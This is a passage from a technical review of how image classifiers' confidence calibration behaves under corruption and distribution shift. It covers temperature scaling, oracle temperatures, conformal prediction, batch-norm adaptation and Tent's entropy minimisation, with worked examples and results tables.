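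By 2025 this exception had become more common. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared three older models (ResNet-50, ViT and Swin Transformer) with three newer ones (ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA). On clean ImageNet images, ConvNeXt was more accurate than ViT (86.2% versus 81.8%) but had a higher ECE (9.4% versus 3.8%) because it was underconfident. Temperature scaling reduced ECE to 1.6% for ConvNeXt and 2.1% for ViT, so most of ConvNeXt's calibration error was general underconfidence that a single temperature could correct.

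They then tested the models on 19 corruptions at five severities. As severity increased, the older models' ECE rose, as in 2019, while the newer models' ECE fell even though they became less accurate. At severities 4 and 5, all four recalibration methods they fitted on clean images made EVA's calibration worse. Temperature scaling raised EVA's ECE by 1.8 points at severity 4 and 3.4 points at severity 5.

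A hypothetical ten-class model shows how this happens. It gives every image in a set the same confidence and divides the remaining probability equally among the other nine classes. A temperature of 0.835 makes its confidence match its accuracy on clean images.

| | Clean | Severity 3 | Severity 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86% | 70% | 50% |
| Confidence before scaling | 76% | 66% | 54% |
| ECE before scaling | 10% | 4% | 4% |
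| Confidence after scaling | 86% | 77% | 65% |
| ECE after scaling | 0% | 7% | 15% |

As corruption increases, the model's confidence falls too slowly throughout, dropping 22 points while accuracy drops 36. Before scaling, the model is underconfident on clean images, so this slower fall at first narrows the gap between confidence and accuracy, and calibration appears to improve. Scaling raises confidence to the right level for clean images, so the slow fall then shows up as overconfidence on corrupted ones.

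This also makes the clean ECE an unsuitable reference score for such a model. The model's ECE can already be lower on corrupted images than on clean ones, so the gap to the reference is negative before any new method is applied. A low ECE at one severity is also unsuitable as a target, since it may come from errors that cancel at that severity.

Hekler and colleagues present their results as a challenge to the earlier view that accuracy and calibration improve together. The challenge holds on clean images, at least for the six models they tested. Under corruption, their results differ less from earlier work, because Minderer and colleagues had already described and explained how the ECE of underconfident models falls. When Hekler and colleagues tested all six models on two natural variants of ImageNet, the newer ones generally had lower ECE than the older ones even after recalibration on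 clean images, so their initial calibration can't explain this advantage.

It is still unclear why these models are underconfident. Pretraining alone can't explain it, because the older ViT was also pretrained on a large version of ImageNet and behaved differently. Hekler and colleagues list architecture, pretraining data, augmentation and regularization as possible causes, but didn't test them separately. Their results may not extend to other pretrained models, such as the better-calibrated foundation models in the 2025 study by Roschewitz and colleagues.

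### Medical and satellite images

The unusual behaviour of the newer models disappeared when Hekler and colleagues fine-tuned them on photographs of skin lesions. On corrupted versions of these photographs, the ECE of every model, including ConvNeXt and BEiT, rose with its error. The architectures had not changed, so Hekler and colleagues attribute the earlier pattern to training, especially pretraining on large numbers of similar images.

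On four medical datasets, the convolutional networks ResNet and ConvNeXt were consistently better calibrated than ViT and BEiT. The advantage that Minderer and colleagues found for non-convolutional designs on ImageNet is therefore not a general rule.

Satellite images are a harder test. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) used 16 image encoders, which turn a picture into a list of numbers, and trained a linear classifier on the output of each while keeping the encoder fixed. Eight encoders had been trained on satellite or aerial images, seven on ordinary photographs, and one was an untrained baseline. For the tests, the researchers added synthetic clouds, sensor noise or motion blur to images from four classification datasets, at five severities.

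On clean images the satellite and general-purpose encoders were almost equally well calibrated, with average ECEs of 3.4% and 3.8%. Clouds lowered the average accuracy of all 16 encoders from 84% to 34% at severity 3 and 15% at severity 5. At severity 5 the ECEs ranged from 32% to 82%. Nearly all the encoders became overconfident, and the satellite encoders more so. On the two datasets where every encoder received the same colour images, the satellite encoders had an ECE of 44% at cloud severity 3, compared with 25% for the general-purpose ones.

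Heavy cloud may hide the ground so completely that no classifier could be accurate, but a classifier that is right 15% of the time can still be calibrated if its confidence is about 15%. These models, however, remained so confident that rejecting uncertain predictions no longer helped. Under the heaviest cloud, almost every prediction would have passed a confidence threshold.

Lehmann and colleagues suggest that the satellite encoders are too insensitive to corruption. Corruption changed these encoders' internal representations less than those of the encoders trained on photographs, but removed just as much useful information. The classifier on top would then receive familiar-looking inputs and stay confident. They base this on correlations across 15 encoders, which they treat as support for a hypothesis rather than proof.

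The best-calibrated models on clean images were not the best-calibrated on corrupted ones, unlike in the 2021 comparison. Lehmann and colleagues compared rankings with Kendall's τ, the share of pairs that are in the same order in both rankings minus the share that are in opposite orders. Between the ECE rankings on clean images and at cloud severity 3, τ was 0.07. Only about 64 of the 120 pairs of encoders kept their order, compared with 60 expected by chance. Accuracy rankings changed less, with a τ of 0.39.

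Noise in the clean ranking may explain part of this. The clean ECEs were close together, and three of the four test sets had only about 1,000 images, too few to separate well-calibrated models reliably. The rankings at severities 3 and 5 agreed much better (τ = 0.72), so the differences on damaged images were probably real. For users who expect damaged images, testing on such images is therefore a better way to choose between models than testing on clean ones.

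Neither temperature scaling nor ensembles prevented the overconfidence. The temperature scaling result confirms the 2019 one, since Lehmann and colleagues also fitted the temperature only on clean images. Their ensemble result is not a fair test of the earlier one, because each ensemble consisted of five linear classifiers on a single frozen encoder, whereas Ovadia and colleagues trained ten complete networks. Five classifiers that receive the same misleading encoder output are likely to make similar predictions, so averaging them hardly lowers their confidence.

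A third method replaced the linear classifier with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that averages over many possible functions instead of choosing one. It roughly halved the ECE under severe cloud but tripled it on clean images. Wen and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they added Mixup to ensembles.

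## Fitting the temperature on corrupted images

Ovadia and colleagues found that a temperature fitted on clean images often leaves a network overconfident on corrupted ones. Researchers who have labelled corrupted images can fit the temperature on those instead, which gives the oracle temperature. For methods that only rescale confidence, the calibration error that remains is a more realistic reference score than zero, because it shows how much a single well-chosen temperature can improve that network's calibration.

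### How researchers find the oracle temperature

*PseudoCal* (Hu, Liang and colleagues, 2023) defines the oracle temperature as the one that gives the lowest NLL on labelled images of the kind the network will be used on. For fog at severity 3, this means ordinary temperature scaling on labelled images with that fog.

Hu and colleagues point out that correct predictions lower the fitted temperature and wrong ones raise it. Corruption causes more mistakes, so the oracle temperature tends to rise with severity unless the logits themselves shrink enough to offset this.

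A deployed system can't use this procedure because its images arrive without labels. The type of corruption may also be unknown, since fog can turn to rain within an hour. Anyone who did have thousands of labelled foggy images could train the network on them, which can improve its predictions as well as its confidence.

### What the oracle temperature is best at

The oracle temperature is the best only among single temperatures, and only for the quantity it minimizes. Hu and colleagues therefore go too far when they call the oracle an upper bound for all other calibration methods.

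Papers also disagree about that quantity. *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (2022), which tests a language model, uses the same term for the temperature with the lowest ECE on the test set. The two definitions can give different temperatures. Writing β for 1/*T*, the slope of one image's NLL is

$$\frac{d\,\text{NLL}}{d\beta} = \sum_k p_k z_k - z_y$$

where $z_y$ is the logit of the true class and the probabilities $p_k$ already include the temperature. The average NLL is therefore lowest when the average logit of the true class equals the average logit that the network's probabilities lead one to expect. This depends on which classes are right when the prediction is wrong, whereas the ECE depends only on whether the prediction is right.

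Suppose fog gives every image the logits 3, 1.5 and 0, as in the previous section's example. The top-scoring class is correct for 45% of the images, the second for another 45% and the third for 10%.

| Temperature | Confidence | ECE | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no scaling) | 78.6% | 33.6% | 1.216 |
| 2 (fitted on clean images) | 59.0% | 14.0% | 1.015 |
| 2.72 (lowest NLL on foggy images) | 52.4% | 7.4% | 1.005 |
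| 4.4 (lowest ECE on foggy images) | 45% | 0% | 1.018 |

The temperature with the lowest NLL leaves the network 7.4 points too confident, because the runner-up is right so often that flatter probabilities would fit the labels worse. In this example the clean temperature closes 58% of the ECE gap to zero, but 75% of the gap to the score at the lowest NLL. A paper that uses an oracle as its reference therefore needs to say how it chose the temperature. (With real images the logits vary, so the two oracles need not lie this far apart.)

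A single temperature also can't calibrate two groups of images that need different corrections. Suppose a two-class network is 90% confident and 90% right on lightly fogged pictures, but 70% confident and 60% right on heavily fogged ones. A temperature of 2.09 lowers the 70% to the correct 60%, but it lowers the 90% to 74%. A method that chooses a temperature for each image could calibrate both groups and beat the oracle. *Sample-dependent Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Improved Calibration* (2022) reports that per-image temperatures gave consistently lower calibration error than one shared temperature as the corruptions in CIFAR-10-C grew stronger.

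The oracle score is also specific to one network. AugMix changes the network itself, so it can score better than a network with standard training and an oracle temperature. The matching reference for AugMix is the AugMix network with its own oracle temperature.

### Labelled corruptions on ImageNet-C

*Robust Calibration with Multi-domain Temperature Scaling* (Yu, Bates and colleagues, 2022) measured how much labels from corrupted images help calibration. It treated the clean images and each corruption at each severity as separate domains, 76 in total. With one temperature fitted on all the domains pooled, a ResNet-50 looked well calibrated on the pooled images but was much worse calibrated on individual domains, such as Gaussian noise at severity 5. Fitting a separate temperature for each domain produced calibrated confidence.

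Their own method tries to reproduce those separate temperatures without being told the corruption:

1. Fit a temperature on labelled images from each of the known domains.
2. Run the images through the network and record the output of its second-to-last layer.
3. Fit a linear regression that predicts a domain's temperature from these outputs.
4. For a new image, predict a temperature and use it to rescale the confidence.

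They tested it on severities or types of corruption that they had left out of the fitting. The table gives the average ECE on these held-out domains.

| Network | No scaling | One pooled temperature | Predicted temperature per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 6.87% | 5.70% | 4.55% |
| EfficientNet-B1 | 6.54% | 4.87% | 4.05% |
| BiT | 6.32% | 6.50% | 4.30% |
| ViT | 4.09% | 4.01% | 3.86% |

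The pooled temperature is a single value fitted on labeled corrupted images and applied to all the held-out domains, whose labels it doesn't use. It is therefore neither a clean temperature nor a full oracle. For BiT, it was slightly worse than no scaling. For ResNet-50, it reduced calibration error by 17%, half the reduction that the predicted temperatures achieved.

On the domains used for fitting, predicted temperatures lowered ResNet-50's ECE further, from 5.80% with the pooled temperature to 3.84%. Roschewitz and colleagues object that the method needs labelled images from several domains that resemble the later shifts, which they consider highly impractical.

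### Calibrating on pixelated images

A user without labelled foggy images can still damage clean labelled images and fit a temperature on those. Salvador, Voleti and colleagues (2021), in *Frustratingly Easy Uncertainty Estimation for Distribution Shift*, did this with a single corruption, pixelation:

1. Set aside 5,000 labelled clean images and make five pixelated copies of the set, one for each severity.
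2. Fit a separate temperature on the clean set and on each copy.
3. Calculate the network's average confidence on the unlabelled test images.
4. Find the set with the closest average confidence and use its temperature.

They also tried a simpler version that fits one temperature on all six sets together and needs no test images at all.

Averaged over the test corruptions in CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C, the matched version had lower ECE than a temperature fitted on clean images, especially at high severities. The tests excluded pixelation, and also brightness, contrast and saturation, which the networks had been trained on. The simpler version also helped at high severities but made calibration worse at low ones, as one would expect when a temperature has to suit both clean and badly damaged images. About 100 test images were enough to estimate the average confidence. Replacing pixelation with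 another corruption made little difference on CIFAR-10, but the choice mattered more for severe corruptions on ImageNet.

Matching by average confidence works only if equal confidence implies equal accuracy. If a network averages 60% confidence on both pixelated and noisy images, but is right on 55% of the pixelated ones and 40% of the noisy ones, the method will choose the same temperature for both and leave the network far too confident on the noisy images. The method would probably also fail for Lehmann and colleagues' satellite encoders, whose classifiers stayed confident under heavy cloud, so it would match heavily clouded images with mildly damaged ones.

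Salvador and colleagues' results on other shifts are less consistent. ImageNet-V2 is a newer collection of photographs built to resemble ImageNet, ImageNet-Sketch contains black-and-white drawings, and Office-Home tests networks on a different style of picture from the labelled ones they were trained on.

| ECE | ImageNet-V2 | ImageNet-Sketch | Office-Home |
|---|---|---|---|
| No scaling | 8.8% | 22.3% | 14.0% |
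| Clean temperature | 4.8% | 16.1% | 13.9% |
| Pixelated set with matching confidence | 4.4% | 10.7% | 14.3% |
| All six sets together | 4.7% | 15.9% | 12.5% |

Matching lowered the ECE on the sketches by a third compared with the clean temperature, but on Office-Home it did slightly worse than no scaling.

Hu and colleagues avoid choosing a corruption by building their fitting set from the unlabelled test images. They blend pairs of images with different predicted classes and label each blend with the predicted class of the image that contributes more. A blend counts as a mistake if the network's prediction for it differs from that label. Blending easily changes the prediction for images near the boundary between two classes, and the network is also most often wrong on these images, so the share of blends counted as mistakes should be close to the network's error rate on the test images.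 They report large improvements even for a network with only 30% accuracy, but they tested changes of picture style and source rather than the corruptions in ImageNet-C.

### Distance, energy and unrelated images

Density-aware calibration adjusts the temperature for each image according to how unusual the network's internal representations of it are. Roschewitz and colleagues measure this by the distance to the image's nearest neighbours at several layers. The method can be added to most other recalibration methods. It is unlikely to help much if corruption barely changes the representations, as Lehmann and colleagues suspect is the case for the satellite encoders.

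Energy-based calibration judges familiarity from the logits. It summarizes them in one number, the energy:

$$E(z) = -\log\sum_k e^{z_k}$$

The logits 4, 2 and 0 have an energy of −4.14, and the smaller logits 3, 1.5 and 0 have an energy of −3.24. The method fits one bell curve, $P_1$, to the energies of correctly classified images, and another, $P_2$, to those of misclassified images together with some unrelated images that belong to none of the classes. The temperature for an image is then

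$$T(z) = T_{\text{clean}} - \theta_1 P_1(E(z)) + \theta_2 P_2(E(z))$$

When the weights $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are positive, an energy typical of correct predictions lowers the temperature, and an energy typical of mistakes raises it. The weights minimize the squared difference between the probabilities and the labels. For unrelated images, the label is zero for every class.

Ordinary temperature scaling can also use unrelated images. Roschewitz and colleagues label them with equal probabilities for all classes and add them to the fitting set. For the earlier set of 100 images with logits 4, 2 and 0, of which 67 show cats, 24 dogs and 9 foxes, the best temperature is 1.98. Adding 10 unrelated images with the same logits raises it to 2.24. On foggy images with logits 3, 1.5 and 0, this lowers confidence from 59% to 56%, closer to the accuracy of 45%. On clean images, it lowers confidence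 from 67% to 63%, below the accuracy of 67%.

### Do these methods work on natural shifts?

Energy-based calibration first showed its strength on CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C, particularly in combination with density-aware calibration. Roschewitz and colleagues didn't use ImageNet-C. They tested whether lessons from artificial corruptions carry over to natural shifts, with 420 models on eight tasks:

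- Two tasks test objects from new subpopulations, such as breeds or varieties missing from the training images.
- Four medical tasks use mammograms, chest X-rays, retinal photographs and tissue slides from other scanners, places or laboratories.
- One task identifies animals in pictures from wildlife cameras at new locations.
- One task moves from photographs to clip art, paintings, sketches and other drawings.

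They compared five training strategies: the usual classification loss, label smoothing, entropy regularization (which rewards less certain predictions), both of these together, and focal loss, which gives less weight to images the network already classifies confidently. They also compared ten methods of recalibrating a trained network. The unrelated images were the same photographs of textures for every task, including the medical tasks.

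For models trained from scratch, recalibrating with the textures gave the lowest calibration errors on shifted images across all eight datasets. Statistical tests found a significant difference between methods with and without textures, but not among the methods that used them. Plain temperature scaling with textures did at least as well as energy-based calibration, so most of the energy-based method's benefit seems to come from the unrelated texture images rather than from its formula. For models built on foundation models, temperature scaling with textures had the best average of clean and shifted calibration on six of the eight datasets.

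For most methods and datasets, a set of textures about 10% as large as the clean fitting set was enough for a good compromise, because using more or fewer textures improved calibration on one kind of image only by worsening it on the other.

Density-aware calibration helped substantially on mammograms, made calibration worse on tissue slides with two of the recalibration methods, and changed little on the chest X-rays and the two subpopulation tasks.

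Training could also improve calibration without later fitting. Of the five strategies, combining label smoothing with entropy regularization gave the lowest ECE on seven of the eight datasets and the lowest Brier score on six. On the two subpopulation tasks, its ECE was half that of standard training. Neither technique worked as consistently alone. After recalibration, however, no training strategy was reliably better than the usual loss.

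Methods that improved calibration on shifted images often worsened it on clean ones. Roschewitz and colleagues saw this on five of the eight datasets, most clearly for methods that used textures. The worked example above suggests that this happens because the unrelated images raise the temperature for every picture, shifted or not. For a network that is already underconfident, like the newer models that Hekler and colleagues tested, a higher temperature could worsen clean calibration without helping under mild corruption. Results on shifted images alone would not show the worse calibration on clean ones.

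The advice also changes for ensembles. Roschewitz and colleagues tested ensembles of three models and found that textures often worsened calibration on both shifted and clean images. Fitting a temperature for each member before averaging worked better on shifted images, while fitting one for the finished ensemble worked better on clean images. Ensembling already reduces overconfidence, so adding another remedy can lower confidence too far, as with Mixup.

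### Prediction sets and oracle calibration

Conformal prediction gives each image a set of plausible classes, called a prediction set, instead of one class with a confidence. Coverage is the share of images whose set contains the true class. A threshold for including a class, chosen on labelled images, keeps coverage at or above a target such as 80% on average, as long as the test images come from the same distribution as the labelled ones.

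Corruption violates that condition. Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026), in *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, compared oracle calibration, which uses labelled images from the shift, with several other ways of choosing the threshold. Their method needs only unlabelled shifted images. It uses the network's predictions as labels where they are fairly certain and random classes where they are not. The random classes raise the threshold, which makes the prediction sets larger.

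The table gives their results for CIFAR-10 images with added noise and altered contrast, brightness and position. The coverage target is 80%. The average set size can be below 1 because some sets are empty.

| How they chose the threshold | Coverage, moderate shift | Classes per set | Coverage, strong shift | Classes per set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled clean images | 51.5% | 0.86 | 30.0% | 0.83 |
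| Shifted images, predicted labels | 49.5% | 0.80 | 29.1% | 0.79 |
| Shifted images, some random labels | 90.9% | 3.84 | 78.4% | 4.84 |
| Oracle calibration | 79.8% | 2.34 | 80.0% | 5.06 |

Under the moderate shift, their method has higher coverage than the oracle, but this doesn't make it better, because the target was 80% and the extra coverage adds one and a half classes per image to the prediction sets. When Siahkali and colleagues adjusted the thresholds so that both methods reached exactly 80%, the average set sizes differed by at most about 0.01 classes on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Both methods rank the classes by the same score, so the labels only improve the threshold, much as they only improve the temperature in temperature scaling.

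On CIFAR-10-C, they tested shot noise at all five severities. Among the methods that used no labels from the corruption, theirs again stayed closest to oracle calibration, and its sets were larger at high severities. It worked poorly on ImageNet-C, where a random class is usually one of hundreds of implausible ones. With three types of corruption, it reached 99.2% coverage against a target of 90%, but its sets contained an average of 508 of the 1,000 classes, compared with 145 for the oracle.

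*Predicted Class Correction* (Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima, 2026) reports its improvement as a share of an oracle's. The method sets thresholds for ImageNet classes that have no labelled calibration images, and it raises the coverage of the worst-covered class by 5.8 percentage points at the same average set size. This is 42% of the gain of an oracle that sees the test labels, which implies that the oracle gains about 14 points. Even if the oracle's gain were known exactly, the confidence interval for the method's gain (0.6 to 11.0 points) would put the share anywhere between about 4% and 80%.

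## Training on, or adapting to, the test corruptions

Researchers can use labelled corrupted images to train a whole network, as well as to fit a temperature or a threshold. They can also adapt a trained network to unlabelled corrupted images. Both approaches use information about the test corruption that an augmentation method such as AugMix doesn't use, so the best achievable score depends on how much of that information a method is allowed to use.

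### Networks trained on a single corruption

Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (*Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, 2018) trained copies of ResNet-50 from scratch, each on photographs with one kind of distortion, such as blur, low contrast or noise. The photographs showed objects from 16 everyday categories, such as dogs, cars and chairs, so guessing gives an accuracy of about 6%.

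Every network did very well on the distortion it was trained on, better than human observers. On other distortions, it was sometimes slightly better than a network trained on undistorted photographs and sometimes worse. The most striking failures involved uniform noise, which adds a random amount to each pixel, and salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white. People find the two similar, but a network trained on either one performed close to chance on the other.

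Training on more distortions didn't make networks robust to noise they hadn't seen. Two further networks were each trained on every distortion except one of the two kinds of noise. They reached high accuracy on the eight distortions they had seen, but only 11% to 14% on the noise left out of their training. A network trained on that noise got more than 70% right.

Geirhos and colleagues describe this 70% as a lower bound on achievable performance. An error below 30% is therefore possible, and a better network might reduce it further. For example, training for 200 epochs instead of 100 gave higher accuracy on uniform noise.

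Suppose a new method raises accuracy on the unseen noise from 12% to 50%. It closes 43% of the gap to zero error, but 66% of the gap to a specialized network with 30% error. The second figure is a better guide to what is possible on noisy images, but it applies only to that noise. Averaging the scores of 15 specialized networks would give the score of a system that always picks the right network for the image. One network trained on all the corruptions is a more realistic reference for an average such as mCE, and the results from the two networks above suggest that a single network can learn many distortions at once.

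### When training images resemble the test corruptions

*Larger is not Better*, a survey of the field by Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023), repeats the ban on training with the test corruptions. The ban doesn't exclude operations that merely produce similar pictures. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) show in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* that leaving out operations that overlap with the test corruptions, as AugMix does, may therefore not be enough. They trained each network on CIFAR-10 with only one type of operation, overlaying several altered copies of a picture as AugMix does. None of the operations was motion blur, but geometric operations, whose overlaid copies can resemble blur, still lowered the error on motion blur considerably, while colour operations didn't help.

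To measure this similarity, they represent each operation or corruption *t* by a list of numbers *f*(*t*), the average change that it causes in the last hidden layer of a network trained on ordinary images. The distance from a set of augmentations to a corruption is then

$$d = \min_{a \in A}\big\|f(a) - \mathbb{E}_c[f(c)]\big\|$$

where *A* contains 100,000 randomly drawn augmentations and the average runs over random versions of the corruption. The minimum means that one very similar augmentation is enough for a small distance, however different the others are.

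Mintun and colleagues chose the minimum because of an experiment in which they trained on impulse noise and motion blur in varying proportions. The error on impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the training images contained it. A few similar images can therefore have nearly the same effect as training on the corruption itself.

They then trained a network with each of the 512 possible subsets of AugMix's nine operations. For 12 of the 15 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, but not for brightness, the rank correlation between distance and error was above 0.6, so networks trained on images more like the corrupted ones usually made fewer mistakes.

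Similarity is a likely explanation for much of the benefit, although the correlation alone doesn't prove it. A subset with more operations is more likely to include something close to any given corruption, but it also gives more varied training images, which might help in general. Further evidence comes from the results on motion blur and from how specific the effects were. Adding horizontal shifts moved the training images closer to motion blur and not to impulse noise, while adding solarizing did the opposite.

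Mintun and colleagues built CIFAR-10-C-bar and ImageNet-C-bar from corruptions chosen to be unlike the original ones. ImageNet-C-bar has ten corruptions, including brown noise, checkerboards and sparkles. Augmentation methods designed for robustness did significantly worse on these new corruptions, though some still beat standard training. A good ImageNet-C score can therefore reflect both general robustness and similarity between the training augmentations and the 15 test corruptions, and a score on dissimilar corruptions helps separate the two. If a method's training images closely resemble a test corruption, the fairer reference for that corruption is a network trained on it.

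### Replacing the stored means and variances

The simplest form of test-time adaptation changes only the batch normalization layers, which most convolutional networks contain. These networks measure how strongly each of many patterns, such as edges at a certain angle, appears at each position in an image. For each pattern, a batch normalization layer subtracts the mean of these values and divides by their standard deviation, so that later layers receive values on a consistent scale. After training, the network normally keeps using the means and standard deviations computed from its training images, which no longer fit when fog or noise changes the values.

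Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, correct this as follows:

1. Run a batch of *n* unlabelled corrupted images through the network.
2. At each batch normalization layer, calculate the mean $\mu_t$ and variance $\sigma_t^2$ of each pattern's values over the batch.
3. Combine them with the stored mean $\mu_s$ and variance $\sigma_s^2$:

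$$\bar{\mu} = \frac{N}{N+n}\,\mu_s + \frac{n}{N+n}\,\mu_t, \qquad \bar{\sigma}^2 = \frac{N}{N+n}\,\sigma_s^2 + \frac{n}{N+n}\,\sigma_t^2$$

4. Normalize with the combined values, pass the result to the next layer and predict as usual.

The number *N* sets how much the stored values count. At *N* = 0 the network uses only the test images, and as *N* grows its behaviour approaches the original. The network's weights do not change.

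Suppose the stored mean is 2 and the stored variance is 1, but a batch of 8 foggy images has a mean of 5 and a variance of 4. A value of 7 is ordinary for these images because it is one standard deviation above their mean. The original network would normalize it to (7 − 2) / 1 = 5, an extreme value. With *N* = 0, it becomes (7 − 5) / 2 = 1. With *N* = 16, the combined mean is 3 and the combined variance is 2, so it becomes (7 − 3) / √2 ≈ 2.8.

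The table gives mCE on ImageNet-C for ResNet-50. DeepAugment, in the last row, alters training images by passing them through a neural network and distorting the network's internal representations.

| Training | No adaptation | Batches of 8 images | Thousands of images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.7 | 65.0 | 62.2 |
| AugMix | 65.3 | 55.4 | 51.0 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 53.6 | 48.4 | 45.4 |

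Adaptation lowers the standard network's mCE by 14.5 points, which is 19% of the gap to zero and 32% of the gap to 30.9, the score it would have if corruption did not affect it. The adapted standard network does better than AugMix without adaptation, but the comparison is uneven because only the standard network has used the test images. When both adapt, AugMix leads by 11.2 points, almost the same as its 11.4-point lead when neither does.

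Small batches are risky if the network discards its stored values (*N* = 0), because a few images give poor estimates. The standard network then needs a batch of about 8 images to do better than without adaptation, and it gets most of the improvement by 32 to 64. If the network keeps some weight on the stored values, even one image helps. With *N* = 16, adapting to each image separately lowers mCE from 76.7 to 71.4.

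### Should papers always report adapted scores?

Schneider and colleagues argue that every paper using ImageNet-C should report adapted scores alongside the standard ones. The standard test treats each image as if it were the first with its corruption. In practice, a hospital's scanner produces the same kind of image all day, dirt stays on a factory camera, and a car can spend many minutes in one sandstorm. A system in these settings can collect unlabelled images and adapt to them, so the standard score underestimates how well it could perform.

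The argument depends on the images in a batch sharing a corruption. When Schneider and colleagues shuffled all the corruptions and severities of ImageNet-C together, adaptation lowered ResNet-50's error only from 61.1% to 60.9%. Two versions of the network without batch normalization had errors of about 57% on the same images, so for mixed corruptions the choice of network mattered more than adaptation.

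The benefit also disappears for some models trained on far more data. A ResNeXt-101 trained only on ImageNet improved from 66.6 to 56.7 mCE. The same network pretrained on 3.5 billion Instagram images, which may already have included similar corruptions, stayed at about 51.7. A larger version of the pretrained network got worse, going from 45.7 to 47.3.

Adapted scores are worth reporting, but they measure something different from unadapted scores. The adapted score for a realistic batch size is more useful to someone whose camera has one persistent fault, while the unadapted score is a better guide for photographs uploaded by thousands of strangers.

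### Adapting by making predictions more certain

Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, go a step further and train part of the network during testing. With no labels to learn from, they minimize the entropy of the predictions:

$$H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$$

Entropy is high when the probabilities are spread out and zero when one class has 100%. Probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% have an entropy of 0.90, and 90%, 8% and 2% have an entropy of 0.38. Wang and colleagues chose entropy as the target because predictions with lower entropy were more often right, even on corrupted images.

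For each batch, Tent calculates new means and variances, predicts the classes and measures the average entropy of its predictions. It then slightly adjusts the scale and shift that each batch normalization layer applies after normalizing, to lower this entropy. These scales and shifts make up less than 1% of the network's parameters. The change takes effect from the next batch.

At severity 5, a 26-layer network has an error of 40.8% on CIFAR-10-C. New means and variances alone reduce this to 17.3%, and Tent, which also minimizes entropy, reduces it to 14.3%. The corresponding errors on CIFAR-100-C are 67.2%, 42.6% and 37.3%. On both datasets, most of the improvement comes from the new means and variances.

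On ImageNet-C the second step matters more. The errors below are plain averages over all corruptions and severities, for ResNet-50.

| Method | Information from the test corruption | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | None | 60.8% |
| AugMix | None | 51.7% |
| Standard, new means and variances | Unlabelled images | 49.3% |
| Tent, predicting as images arrive | Unlabelled images seen so far | 44.0% |
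| Tent, predicting after adapting to all images | All the unlabelled images | 42.3% |
| AugMix, new means and variances | Unlabelled images | 40.2% |

AugMix without adaptation closes 25% of the gap between standard training and the clean error of 23.9%, or 49% if the reference is instead the 42.3% in the fifth row. AugMix with new means and variances does better than 42.3%, so that figure isn't a limit either.

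Lower entropy doesn't guarantee fewer mistakes. When Wang and colleagues took a network trained on handwritten digits and adapted it to photographed house numbers, its error rose from 71.3% to 79.8%.

### What minimizing entropy does to confidence

Temperature scaling shows why this objective can harm calibration. If a network could change only its temperature, and β stands for 1/*T*, the entropy of a prediction would change at the rate

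$$\frac{dH}{d\beta} = -\beta\,\text{Var}_p(z)$$

where the variance is that of the logits, weighted by the predicted probabilities. It is positive unless all the logits are equal, so entropy always falls as the temperature does, and confidence approaches 100%. Fitting a temperature by NLL stops before that point because labels reveal the mistakes. Without labels, nothing in the entropy distinguishes a confident mistake from a confident right answer.

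The earlier images have logits 4, 2 and 0, and 67% of them show cats. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 reduces the entropy of their predictions from 0.44 to 0.09. It also raises confidence from 87% to 98% and the ECE from 20% to 31%, without changing any predicted class. Tent adjusts scales and shifts instead of a temperature, but larger scales can enlarge the logits in much the same way.

Adaptation can still improve calibration if accuracy rises enough. On CIFAR-10-C at severity 5, the unadapted network has 59.2% accuracy, so its average confidence could be up to 40.8 points too high. After Tent, accuracy is 85.7%, so the excess can be at most 14.3 points. Harder images leave more room for overconfidence. With an error of 44.0% on ImageNet-C, a network pushed towards complete certainty would be up to 44 points too confident. If a network starts out underconfident, like the newer models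 that Hekler and colleagues tested, the confidence added by adaptation might improve its calibration at first.

Adaptation changes the logits, so a temperature fitted beforehand is no longer reliable. The matching reference for calibration is the adapted network with its own oracle temperature.

*Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time* (2024), a survey of these methods, warns that mistakes can also build up, because each update makes the network more certain of predictions that may be wrong. EATA, a later method, updates only on images whose predictions have low entropy. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts* (2023), SAR uses the same filter and also steers the network towards parameter values where small changes barely affect the entropy.

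### Collapse to one class, and attempts to prevent it

The extreme case is a network that confidently gives nearly every image the same class, which makes the entropy zero. Kang and Guo (2026), in *CAMA*, studied this collapse in models like CLIP, which classify an image by comparing its internal representation with those of the class names. Corruption makes the representations of different images more alike, so the same class name tends to win for many of them. If every image in a batch ranks that class first, its average probability $\bar{p}$ satisfies

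$$\bar{p} \ge e^{-\bar{H}}$$

where $\bar{H}$ is the average entropy. At an average entropy of 0.5 the class has at least 61% of the probability, and at 0.1 at least 90%. Lowering the entropy therefore makes the bias worse.

Tent collapsed on at least some CIFAR-10-C corruptions with six of the seven models that Kang and Guo tested. In those cases it assigned between 61% and 96% of the images to one class on average, when the true share was 10%. The set-up may partly explain this. Two of the models have batch normalization in their image encoders, but Kang and Guo did not replace the stored means and variances there, the step that gave Tent most of its improvement on CIFAR-10-C. The other models mostly normalize each image separately and have no stored values to replace.

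The same inequality gives an idea of how bad the calibration can get, because a single prediction with entropy *H* has a confidence of at least $e^{-H}$. SAR restores the original network whenever a running average of the entropy falls below 0.2, which implies an average confidence above 82%. On ImageNet-C this happened 11 times with a ConvNeXt version of CLIP, and SAR's overall accuracy was 1.6%. If accuracy was similar at those moments, confidence was about 80 points too high. (SAR ignores uncertain images when it updates, so the average may not cover all predictions.)

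CAMA, Kang and Guo's own method, first processes a few batches without changing the network, and estimates how common each class is from the order in which the network ranks the classes for each image. It then minimizes

$$\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} H(p_i) + \lambda\,\text{KL}[\bar{p} \,\|\, \pi]$$

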